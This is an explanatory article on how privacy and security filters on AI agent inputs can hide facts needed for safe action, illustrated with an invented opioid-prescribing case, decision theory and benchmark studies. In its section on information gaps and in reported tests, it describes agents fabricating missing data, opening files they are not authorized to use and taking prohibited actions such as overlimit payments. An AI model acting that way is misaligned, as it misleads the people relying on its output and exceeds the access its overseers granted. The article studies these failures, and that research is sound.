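# When Input Filtering Hides Information an AI Agent Needs to Act Safely

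## What input filters do and how they can leave an agent short of information

An input filter is any step that removes, alters or blocks material before an AI system reads it. Organisations use these filters with AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as calling software tools or submitting forms, as well as producing text. The filters are usually meant to protect people's privacy and keep out harmful content, but they can also remove a fact the agent needs to act safely.

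Ruth Keller, an invented patient, is 67, left a heroin detox programme on 3 March 2026, broke a hip on 24 March and is now ready to go home after surgery. The hospital's agent has to draft a discharge medication plan from a copy of the notes in which a filter has blanked the age, both dates and the detox. The remaining notes describe a patient with a repaired hip and a lot of pain, for whom a short course of a strong opioid is an ordinary prescription. It could be fatal for Keller, because three weeks without heroin is long enough to lose much of one's tolerance to opioids. Keller's age would be a reason to start with a low dose even without the detox.

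Developers are already testing agents on work like this. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from real hospital cases, in which a language model reads from and writes to patient records at a doctor's request. Two of its four scenarios are medication safety and discharge planning. Leading models were still unreliable on the benchmark.

### From the chart to the prescription

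Keller's note passes through five stages: a source, a detector, a transformation, the model and the action. Information can be missing before any filtering happens. The source is whatever the hospital lets the agent open, so if the detox stay is recorded only in another clinic's file, the agent won't have it.

The detector marks text that appears to identify someone. The simplest detectors match patterns, such as the shape of a phone number. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested this approach on a workflow that turns résumés into profiles. Pattern matching caught 88.9% of the personal data and missed every name not listed in advance. Three designs that used trained name-recognition software caught all the personal data in the same test. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds, compared with roughly nine seconds for the call to the language model, so filtering need not add much delay.

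The facts a filter removes depend on what its detector looks for. OpenAI (2026) released a small detection model, Privacy Filter, that detects eight categories of sensitive text, including names, addresses, dates and passwords. Health conditions are not among them, so it would probably flag the two dates but not "heroin detox". A hospital that wanted to hide the addiction would have to add its own rule.

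Privacy Filter only finds and marks the spans. In the transformation stage, the system around it masks, removes or replaces them, or sends them to a person for review. This stage can cause harm even when the detector is entirely right. For example, "3 March 2026" is correctly marked as a date tied to Keller, but the medication plan needs that date.

The model then works with what is left. The gap is hard to see by the last stage, when the model acts. The draft order contains a drug, a dose and a sensible-looking reason, so a doctor who signs it without checking the original chart sees no sign that anything is missing.

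Filters may also check only some of the text that reaches the model. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, the manual page for a filter sold by Amazon's cloud business (PII is personally identifiable information), the filter does not check the results that tools return to the model. An agent behind this filter could receive the doctor's message with Keller's age blanked out, then get the age in full when it looks up a record.

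### One sentence, six transformations

The table applies each common transformation to this sentence: "Ruth Keller, 67, of Dayton left heroin detox on 3 March 2026, and on 24 March Keller broke a hip." "Reversible" means that whoever holds the key can undo the transformation, but the agent does not hold the key.

| Transformation | What the agent reads | Reversible? | Do the two mentions of Keller still match? |
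|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | [REDACTED], [REDACTED], of [REDACTED] left [REDACTED] on [REDACTED], and on [REDACTED] [REDACTED] broke a hip. | No | No |
| Generalization | [PERSON], aged 65–69, of [CITY] left addiction treatment in 2026, and in 2026 [PERSON] broke a hip. | No | No |
| Pseudonymization | [PERSON-1], [AGE-1], of [CITY-1] left heroin detox on [DATE-1], and on [DATE-2] [PERSON-1] broke a hip. | Yes, with a stored mapping | Yes |
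| Realistic surrogates | Helen Marsh, 64, of Toledo left heroin detox on 2 January 2026, and on 19 August Marsh broke a hip. | Only if someone kept the mapping | Yes, if the stand-in is consistent |
| Date shifting | Ruth Keller, 67, of Dayton left heroin detox on 14 January 2026, and on 4 February Keller broke a hip. | Yes, with the offset | Yes; it leaves names alone |
| Blocking | A preset message instead of the note | Nothing to reverse | No text arrives |

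Redaction replaces text with a blank or a fixed marker that reveals nothing about the original. Generalization replaces a detail with a broader category. The result is accurate but less precise, so two dates that both become "2026" could be a day apart or most of a year apart.

Pseudonymization replaces each identifier with its own consistent stand-in. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, used a version in which every "London" in a document becomes location 1 and every "Berlin" location 2. Their software stores the mapping and puts the original words back into the model's answer. In Keller's case, this would restore the name on the plan but would not change the dose, because the model chose the dose while the age was still a placeholder. The agent can tell that DATE-1 and DATE-2 are different days, but not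 which came first or how far apart they are.

Realistic surrogates are invented but plausible values. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that if the filter misses a real name, the reader cannot pick it out from the fakes around it. But surrogates can also mislead an agent that has to act. In the table, the filter drew the two dates independently, so the three weeks between them became more than seven months, and nothing in the sentence shows that it was changed.

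Date shifting avoids that error by moving every date in a record by the same amount, which preserves the 21-day interval. A similar method counts days from a fixed event. Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues (2026) used it on Australian child protection reports in *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, replacing dates with offsets from the day of the report.

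The same work uses two fictional reports to show why it matters who is who. In one, a drunk father comes home and hits the mother in the face; in the other, he hits the child. The two reports are identical after redaction, and also when every name becomes "[PERSON]". Numbered pseudonyms show that the victim in the second report is a third person, but not that this person is a child. Lukmanjaya and colleagues therefore replaced names with roles, such as mother, father and child, which keeps the fact a child protection worker would act on.

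Blocking withholds the whole input. The filter that AWS documents offers blocking as an alternative to masking. When set to block, it rejects everything if it detects even one item, and returns a message the operator wrote beforehand.

### Why organisations filter, and what US health law asks for

Privacy law is the most common reason for filtering. Ford and colleagues note that most jurisdictions legally protect health data, and that using it for purposes beyond a patient's care without the patient's consent generally requires de-identification, which means removing or altering identifiers so that a record no longer readily points to a person. In the UK and the EU, pseudonymized text still counts as personal data, so the law applies even after filtering. Without filtering, an agent would sometimes get no document at all. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, offer their filtering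 tool as a response to privacy uncertainty in EU countries, which they describe as a potential blocker to using language models.

Confidentiality is a separate reason to filter inputs. Keller may have told a doctor about the heroin on the understanding that only the people providing treatment would know. Security is another reason. An attacker can put text in a document in the hope that the model will obey it as an instruction (prompt injection), and users can ask for help with crimes. When AWS announced its filtering product, it listed filters for both, along with word filters that block inputs containing profanity or, if the customer chooses, competitors' names.

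The best-known privacy standard for filters is the de-identification rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives two ways to de-identify data. Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", and documents the analysis. The US health department, HHS, sets no number for "very small" and lets the expert tailor the data to the recipient, for instance by keeping exact ages but making locations less precise.

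Safe Harbor, the other route, requires the organisation to remove 18 types of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The organisation must also not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. The identifiers include names, most geographic units smaller than a state, phone and record numbers, and full-face photographs. Dates tied to the patient, such as birth, admission and discharge, are reduced to the year, and HHS applies this to laboratory test dates too. Ages over 89 go into a single category of 90 or older, and so does anything that implies such an age. For example, if a patient was born in 1910 and treated in 2010, the birth year becomes "on or before 1920".

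Filter lists include dates, ages and places because they are quasi-identifiers, details that do not name a person but can help identify one when combined. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. When the date of birth is shortened to the year and the ZIP code to three digits, the figure drops to about 0.04%.

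Safe Harbor would remove Keller's name and the city and cut both dates to "2026", but it would leave the age of 67 and the mention of heroin. The filter in the opening case therefore went well beyond the checklist. That is easy to do, because AWS offers age as a standard type for masking, with no cut-off at 89. The three-week interval would be lost even under a filter that followed Safe Harbor exactly.

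De-identification also serves a different purpose from the agent's. HHS presents it as a way to support secondary uses of records, such as research and policy studies, and concedes that it loses information. An agent prescribing for one patient often needs the exact dates that a researcher with ten thousand records can often do without. Yet the HIPAA list is now used far outside its original setting, and *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* describes it as a commonly used set of targets for automatic tools. A different part of the same regulation fits the agent's situation better, because it requires hospitals to limit routine disclosures to "the amount reasonably necessary to achieve the purpose". If the purpose is a safe opioid decision, a recent heroin detox is surely within that amount.

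### Precision, recall and the pull towards over-redaction

Two numbers describe how well a filter finds what it is looking for. Recall is the share of identifying items that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the items it removes that were in fact identifying. With TP for identifying items removed, FN for identifying items missed and FP for false positives (harmless items removed), they are:

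- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose Keller's note contains 10 identifying words, and the filter removes 12 words, 9 of them identifying. Recall is 9/10, or 90%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%. One identifying word has leaked, and three non-identifying words have been lost. Both figures would be the same whether those three words were "the", "on" and "Tuesday" or the name of a drug.

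Builders can usually trade precision against recall, and privacy teams tend to choose recall. Deußer and colleagues used a detector tuned for recall. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tried several prompts for a de-identification model and kept the one with the highest recall. This preference makes sense for a privacy team because a leaked name is an irreversible breach for which someone is clearly responsible. A missing drug name causes harm later in the process, to someone who may never learn that the filter was the cause.

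The drawback is over-redaction, the removal of text that was not identifying or that the task needed. It grows quickly because identifying words are rare. The hospital discharge summaries in the tests by Aghakasiri and colleagues averaged 1,524 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 70 were sensitive. A filter that caught all 70 and wrongly flagged just 5% of the rest would remove about 73 harmless tokens, so its precision would be about 49% despite perfect recall.

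Real results can be much worse, and a precision score from one kind of document is a poor guide to precision on another. On 204 referral letters to rheumatologists, a widely used clinical model, ClinicalBERT, removed 6,806 identifying tokens, missed 474 and removed 27,397 that were not on the list of identifiers. Its recall was 0.93 and its precision 0.20, though the precision is somewhat understated because the scoring counted removing the names of doctors and clinics as an error. The same model reached a precision of 0.89 on the discharge summaries, but those came from a database on which it had trained.

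OpenAI similarly warns that its own detector can redact too much in medical, legal and financial work, removing context that later decisions depend on. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* uses the term "collateral masking" for false positives that hide clinical facts.

### What an agent can do about a gap

After the filter has run, Keller's agent faces an information gap because the plan requires a detail that the agent's permitted sources do not contain. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such gaps in web forms, where a form has a field for information the user never supplied. The agent can leave the field blank, ask the user, or search sources that it can reach but has no permission to use. Some models in the experiments instead made up a plausible email address.

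The agent then has four fallbacks, with consequences ranging from a delayed discharge to a dangerous prescription. It could stop, hand back the unfinished plan, and report that the history is missing. It could ask the doctor whether the patient has used opioids before. It could fabricate an answer, writing "no history of substance use" because most hip patients have none. Or it could escalate its access by opening the addiction clinic's file, which the hospital's login can reach but the agent isn't authorized to open.

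All four depend on the agent noticing the gap. A row of [REDACTED] markers is easy to notice, but when the filter inserts a realistic surrogate or cleanly deletes a sentence, nothing shows that the note was changed, and the agent may carry on as if it were complete.

Any of the four responses can come with reconstruction, which means inferring the removed detail from what the filter left in place. If Keller's chart still lists weekly counselling and a take-home kit of naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, a capable model may well guess the heroin addiction. It might then stop, ask the doctor a specific question, invent a detox date to fit its guess, or open the clinic's file to check. The guess could save Keller's life, but it would also defeat the filter that was hiding the addiction. Reconstruction doesn't have to involve re-identification, which means working out whom a record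 describes. The agent can infer the addiction without learning Ruth Keller's name.

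## How to calculate the cost of missing information

The cost of a missing fact depends on the decision the agent has to make without it. Keller's detox stay is vital to an opioid prescription but irrelevant to booking a wheelchair. Decision theory measures this cost as the value of information, which is the expected loss of the best action without the fact minus the expected loss of the best action with it. Expected loss is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

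In symbols, L(a, s) is the loss from action a when the true situation is s, E is an average, and x is the fact:

- value of x = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, s) | x]]

The agent has to pick one action for everyone in the term before the minus sign, but can pick a different action for each value of x in the term after it.

### A worked prescribing example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent chooses a painkiller for patients recovering from surgery, 5% of whom have a history of opioid addiction. An opioid causes 100 units of harm to a patient with that history and 0 to anyone else. An alternative drug causes 2 units of harm to any patient, because it controls pain less well.

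| What the agent has | What it does | Expected loss per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The history | Alternative for the 5%, opioid for the rest | 0.1 |
| No history, but it can ask | Asks, then alternative for the histories it finds | 1.09 |
| No history, and it knows the filter removed it | Alternative for everyone | 2 |
| No history, and it takes silence to mean "none" | Opioid for everyone | 5 |

If the agent can see the patient's history, the only loss comes from giving the weaker drug to 5% of patients, an average of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per patient. Without the history, the agent has to give every patient the same drug. The opioid has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the weaker drug has a loss of 2, so the agent picks the weaker drug. The history is therefore worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 per patient.

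Asking the doctor recovers part of that. Suppose a question adds 0.5 in delay and attention, reveals 90% of histories and never produces a false alarm. The total is then 1.09, made up of 0.5 for the question, 0.09 for giving the weaker drug to the 4.5% of patients whose history comes out, and 0.5 for giving opioids to the 0.5% whose history doesn't.

The opioid stops being the better choice once the probability of a history passes 2%, since 100 × 0.02 = 2. An agent can therefore be 95% sure that a patient has no history and still be wrong to prescribe it. This is a problem for the common design in which an agent asks a question only when its confidence falls below a threshold. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with the calculation above. Its agent estimates how likely each answer is and how much each would improve its final choice, and it asks only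 if the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. The probabilities still come from the model, so an agent that wrongly assigns a history zero probability will not ask about it.

Some facts sound important but are worth nothing because knowing them wouldn't change the agent's decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used optimisation software to compute the value of each hidden fact in 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff, based on the worst-case loss instead of the average. In one task, the agent plans a blend of candy without today's ingredient prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so knowing it is worth zero. Knowing the price of maltose has value because it changes the best blend.

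The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, knowing that one vehicle had to return early was worth 0.353 to an agent with only the written records, but 0.007 to an agent that knew all the other hidden facts. Knowing about a limit on ride times was worth 0 to the first agent and 0.141 to the second. A hospital therefore can't score each field of a chart once and let its filter remove the low-scoring ones.

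Agents can't reliably work out which missing facts matter. The three models that regularly asked questions in these tests uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that would not. On a scale where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 is an unworkable one, the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.03 when given all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them.

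### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

In the formula, the value of a fact is never negative. An agent that learns x can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, so its expected loss cannot rise. The value is zero when the same action is best whatever x turns out to be.

The philosopher I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the argument back to Hosiasson's 1931 paper and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the argument to uncertain evidence, such as a smudged entry that might read "heroin". In 1966, Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, developed the idea into a theory of what information is worth, measured as the most a decision-maker should pay to learn a fact before acting. In the prescribing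 example, seeing the history is worth 1.9 to the agent, while the doctor's less reliable answer is worth only 1.41.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a stronger result that applies directly to filters. Suppose a filter rewrites each note using only the note itself and perhaps some randomness, as when it invents surrogate names. The output is then a "garbling" of the original. Blackwell showed that an ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the original as with the garbling, for any decision and any losses. Conversely, if one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it.

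Redaction, generalization, surrogates and date shifting all produce garblings, so none of them can help an ideal agent. But Blackwell's result leaves many pairs of filters unranked. For example, if one filter strips ages and another strips dates, neither output is a garbling of the other. The agent needs the dates to judge how much tolerance Keller has lost, but the age matters more for the starting dose. Neither filter is safer in general, so a hospital has to specify the decision before comparing them.

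### When more information does hurt

An ideal decision-maker has coherent probabilities, knows how the information reached it, thinks without using time or compute, and treats text only as evidence. Good's theorem can fail for an agent that departs even slightly from this ideal. *Can free evidence be bad?*, a philosophical paper on the value of information, shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 1% and 10%". Language models are much further from the ideal than these agents.

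Extra information can also distract a model. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found that added material did the most harm when it overlapped with the information needed to solve a problem, for instance by suggesting a competing rule. Irrelevant material seems less harmful. When *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to short logic problems, most models stayed stable with 32 rules and some made no errors with 128, though one fell to 65% accuracy with 64. So in a medical chart, an out-of-date medication list or a note about a brother's addiction is probably more dangerous than ten pages of billing codes.

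Bias can also make a true fact harmful. Suppose an agent that sees "heroin" refuses the patient any pain relief instead of choosing the alternative drug. If the loss from untreated pain is more than 40 on the example's scale, showing the agent the history produces an expected loss above 0.05 × 40 = 2, and patients as a group would be better off with the filter on. It would be better to fix the agent, but a hospital that buys its model may not be able to.

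Planted instructions (prompt injection) break the assumption that text is only evidence, and no theorem about beliefs covers them. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this danger from missing evidence. Existing security tests such as AgentDojo add hostile instructions to what an agent's tools return, while EpiSEM-Bench removes true facts.

Finally, giving the agent information can harm the patient, because the agent may pass it on. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) studied models that remove something from a document and then describe the removal in the version that recipients see. The formula leaves out the harm from such leaks. In the example, showing the history saves 1.9 per patient, or 38 for each patient who has a history. The filter is worth having only if the expected harm from leaks exceeds 38 for each of those patients, which is more than a third of the harm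 of a wrong opioid. Asking the doctor doesn't avoid this risk, since the answers return 90% of the histories to the agent, but it does let a person decide each time whether to share.

### Why a silent deletion is worse than a marked one

A filter can delete Keller's detox without trace or leave a marker in its place. The marker tells the agent that the history is missing, so it chooses the alternative drug and incurs a loss of 2. If there is no marker and the agent assumes that a patient with no recorded history has none, it gives everyone the opioid and incurs a loss of 5. It would have done better with no notes and only the knowledge that 5% of such patients have a history.

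Such an agent also has no reason to ask. It assigns zero probability to a history, so it calculates an expected loss of zero for giving the opioid and 0.5 for asking a question first. Spot checks may miss the error because the opioid is the right drug for 95% of patients. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on whether they established the necessary facts before acting, and counts a correct action without that support as a failure. An agent that gives everyone the opioid would fail that test on every patient.

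The mistake is easy to make because doctors usually write down a heroin addiction when they know about it, so silence in an unfiltered chart is evidence that the patient doesn't have one. Filtering makes that silence uninformative, but the chart looks the same. Language models are also bad at noticing gaps. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked them to identify the missing parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models then available, scored only 69.6%. Marking each gap with a visible placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average in the three models retested. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing. These models are old, but an agent in a hospital has a harder task because it never sees the original.

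Newer models still act on incomplete evidence. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a user asks the agent to pay $42,800, which exceeds the approver's $30,000 limit. The tools return accurate information but no longer include the limit. GPT-6-Luna took a prohibited action in 3.0% of 300 tasks with complete evidence and in 21.0% with safety facts removed. That comparison somewhat overstates the change, because a task counted as a failure if any of several deletions led to a prohibited action. Averaged over the deletions, the rate was 7.9%, still more than double the rate with complete evidence.

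Telling the agent about the gap helps, though not with every model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested agents on a search index with every passage that could answer the question deleted. When the search tool returned irrelevant passages, as it normally did, three of the agents declined to answer 24.4% of the time. When it returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, they declined 83.7% of the time, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The message barely changed the behavior of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory. That is sensible for questions about Wikipedia, where they were right 39% of the time without a supporting passage. But a model has no memory of the patient, Ruth Keller, so it would be guessing about her.

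*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar contrast in other software tools. Partial data led agents to make up answers, but they did so only 11–15% of the time after being explicitly denied permission.

A second model that checks the first one's work may not notice missing information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight AI judge designs on clinical notes that each contained one planted error. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79–0.94 at telling a note with added or altered content from its clean version, and 0.50–0.63 when the error was an omission. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A judge that reads the same filtered chart as the agent could not list the facts that were filtered out.

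An agent can reduce this loss by treating "no" and "unknown" as different values. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) used a prompt that allows three answers (yes, no and not documented) about matters such as current substance use. The prompt doesn't let the model answer "no" just because a note doesn't mention the matter. *SilentProbe* (2026) recommends a similar distinction for databases, since an empty result can mean that no record matches or that the database doesn't support that search. In the prescribing example, "not documented" keeps the probability at 5% instead of zero, and the loss at 2 instead of 5.

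A marker can also reveal what it hides. Suppose the filter blanks "heroin detox" on Keller's chart and leaves "no history of drug use" in place on everyone else's. Anyone who knows the rule can work out what the blank covers. To prevent this, the filter has to put the same marker on every chart, including those that record no drug use.

The agent can't interpret a blank without knowing the rule that produced it. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) uses the Monty Hall puzzle to explain why. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. The car is now twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1, because the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but would have done so only half the time if it was behind door 1. Simply crossing out door 3 would wrongly leave the other two doors equally likely. Crossing out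 excluded possibilities works only if the observation was equally likely under every possibility that remains, a condition called "coarsening at random", which the paper shows holds rather infrequently. A marker meets the condition if it appears on every chart, but not if it appears only on the charts of patients with a history.

### Inferring the removed history with Bayes' rule

Even a perfectly uniform marker hides only the text that it replaces. Suppose the filter leaves the medication list alone, and buprenorphine, a drug that doctors use to treat opioid addiction, appears there for 40% of patients with a history and 0.1% of the rest. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a history once the agent has seen the list:

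- with buprenorphine: (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) ≈ 95%
- without buprenorphine: (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have a history. The list identifies 20 of them to the agent but not the other 30, and it wrongly identifies about one patient who has no history.

In this example, the leak exposes twenty patients' private information without improving anyone's prescription. Patients who aren't on buprenorphine still have about a 3% probability of a history, which is above the 2% break-even point, so a careful agent gives everyone the alternative drug, as it would have without the list. The list becomes useful if the agent can also ask the doctor, because it can skip the question for patients on buprenorphine and catch some histories that asking would miss. The expected loss then falls from 1.09 to about 0.89.

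An agent that takes silence to mean "no history" gains more from the leak. It gives the alternative to patients on buprenorphine and the opioid to everyone else, which lowers its expected loss from 5 to about 3.04. Giving everyone the alternative would still result in a lower expected loss.

The hospital could also remove buprenorphine from the list, along with naloxone, counselling appointments and anything else that hints at addiction. But each removal creates a new gap. An agent that can't see buprenorphine, for example, can't check whether the next drug interacts with it. *RedacBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether sensitive facts can still be inferred after redaction, measured this loss of information across many documents. The most thorough method removed 80.9% of the sensitive statements but preserved only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

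### When the missing data are not a random sample

If a scanner loses one page in twenty at random, the remaining pages are still a fair sample, but a filter that looks for addiction removes pages because of what is on them. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the observed data. Collecting more filtered data doesn't help, because an agent that estimated the rate of addiction from a million filtered charts would still get zero and have high confidence in that estimate.

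The distortion also affects everything correlated with the removed topic. For example, people can catch hepatitis C by sharing needles. Suppose 30% of patients with an addiction history have it, against 1% of other patients. If 500 of 10,000 patients have an addiction history, then 150 of them and 95 of the other 9,500 have hepatitis C, for a total of 245 cases. If the filter withholds every note that mentions addiction, and the hepatitis diagnoses are in the same notes, the agent sees only 95 cases. It would conclude that the disease is less than half as common as it is, even though nobody meant to hide hepatitis. US officials caused this kind of distortion when they removed substance-use claims from Medicaid research data.

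Filtering can make an agent overestimate or underestimate a risk. Suppose an agent reviews past patients to learn how safe opioids are after surgery. If the filter removes addiction histories but leaves the overdose reports, opioids appear to harm 5% of patients with no known risk factors, and the agent will be too reluctant to prescribe them. If the overdose reports mention heroin and the filter removes them too, opioids appear harmless.

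This also limits what a marker can achieve. The careful agent in the prescribing example chose the alternative drug because it knew that 5% of patients have a history. It could not have learned that figure from filtered charts, so someone with access to the unfiltered records has to supply it. If the agent believed the rate was below 2%, it would see the marker, do the calculation correctly and still prescribe the opioid.

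## Benchmark tests of language models on anonymized text

The prescribing example used invented numbers. Researchers measure real losses by giving a language model the same test questions twice, once as written and once filtered, and comparing the scores. Most of these tests use exam questions or short documents with known answers. They measure how well a model reads filtered text, which is only part of what an agent has to do.

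### Five models on eleven benchmarks

Deußer and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, testing five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks in areas such as school science, medicine and translation. Their filter replaced names, places, products and sums of money with numbered placeholders, and software restored the original words before scoring. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, before and after pseudonymization, for five of the benchmarks and the average of all eleven.

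| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Teuken-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Answering from retrieved passages | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.53 → 0.31 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.21 → 0.18 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
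| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.45 → 0.51 |
| Average of all eleven | | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.46 | 0.28 → 0.26 |

RGB accounts for more than half of every model's average loss. Across the other ten benchmarks, no model lost more than about 0.03 on average. But even a small drop in accuracy can be a proportionally large increase in errors. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MedQA fell from 0.88 to 0.83, so its error rate rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths.

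The amount of masking doesn't explain why RGB scores fell so much. RGB questions contained about 79 masked items each, but MuSR questions contained about 67, and MuSR scores barely changed. Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between a benchmark's drop in score and its length or number of masked items. The difference is probably due to how each benchmark uses names. A model solving one of MuSR's murder mysteries has to tell the suspects apart, which numbered placeholders allow, but it doesn't need to know who they are. In RGB, a model may need the name to match the question to the right passage.

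On TruthfulQA, scores rose for four of the five models. Deußer and colleagues suspect that familiar names trigger false associations from training, and that masking the names suresses them. Two other studies fit this explanation. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025) found that models stuck more closely to the supplied text when its names were anonymized. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) found that training models on text with anonymized names, rather than on ordinary text, cut their accuracy on questions with no supporting text from 34.1% to 2.9% but raised their accuracy on other factual questions from 43.1% to 48.1%. Filtering can therefore help when a model's memory is misleading. It would help less with Ruth Keller's chart, because the model has no memories of her to suppress.

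### Two questions that went wrong

In one science question, the model had to identify when a solar eclipse occurs. The correct answer is when the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. The filter replaced "Earth" with location 1 and "Sun" with location 2, but left "Moon" unchanged. The model had answered the original question correctly, but on the filtered version it chose the option in which location 1's shadow falls on location 2.

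This question was still answerable after masking, although Deußer and colleagues use it to argue that masking can make the right answer impossible to identify. The words "solar eclipse" and "Moon" strongly suggest that the two masked locations are the Earth and the Sun. In the right option, the Moon blocks one of them from the other, which describes a solar eclipse whichever is which, so a better model could have chosen it.

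In the second question, a euro cost $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and the model has to identify what happened. The correct answer is that the euro has appreciated. The filter replaced both prices with numbered placeholders, and nothing else in the question indicates which price is higher. The model's answer still stated, with no basis in the filtered text, that a euro now cost more dollars. It then concluded that the euro had lost value, which contradicts that statement.

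No model could have recovered the two prices by reasoning. The best response would have been to report that they were missing, but the benchmark would have marked that response wrong.

### Redaction, generalization and pseudonymization compared

Deußer and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on MedQA, MuSR and RGB with the text anonymized in several ways. On MuSR, the model scored 0.73 on the original text, 0.70 with pseudonymization, 0.58 with generalization and 0.52 with redaction. (The main results give the original score as 0.70, so pseudonymization may not have lowered it.) Replacing each name with a random string, such as "Xj92Lp" for London, worked about as well as numbered placeholders or slightly worse. Showing only the first letters, as in "Lo\*\*\*\*", gave similar results on MedQA and MuSR but much lower scores on RGB.

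The methods that did well give each person or place its own label, so a model can still tell the suspects apart. However, some of the gap comes from scoring, because software can turn "person 2" in an answer back into a name but can't do that with [REDACTED]. A model could therefore reason correctly and still be marked wrong. An agent would have the same problem in practice, since a pharmacy can't fill a prescription when the name on it is redacted.

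This comparison left out realistic surrogates, which other researchers have tested with mixed results. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, and either deleted a statement or replaced it with an invented one. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each version, and a second model scored the answers. When the prompt asked for a concrete task, deleting a health detail made almost no difference to the score (+0.19), but replacing it with an invented one lowered the score by about 13.9. The model treated the invented illness as real and solved the wrong problem. Deleting details about the user's relationships from such prompts, however, lowered the score by 14.25.

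Replacing details with invented ones worked slightly better than deleting them when the user wanted sympathy or wanted to see how a financial calculation works. This pattern makes sense, because a made-up income is good enough to demonstrate a method, while a false date in Keller's medication plan could do more harm than a blank. The exact figures are uncertain because the 384 prompts are spread over 42 combinations of task and detail.

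In *CIPHER*, Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent pattern. They compared redacted records with versions that had the blanks filled in with plausible details, using questions that require a model to combine many records. Across 21 combinations of method and record type, the filled-in versions raised Llama 3.3 70B's score in 12, lowered it in eight and left one unchanged. The filled-in versions helped most on Indian police reports, raising the score by 7.6 points on average, though some of the details may have been the original words. On consumer complaints they lowered the score by 5.5 points, perhaps because the invented names and places were distracting.

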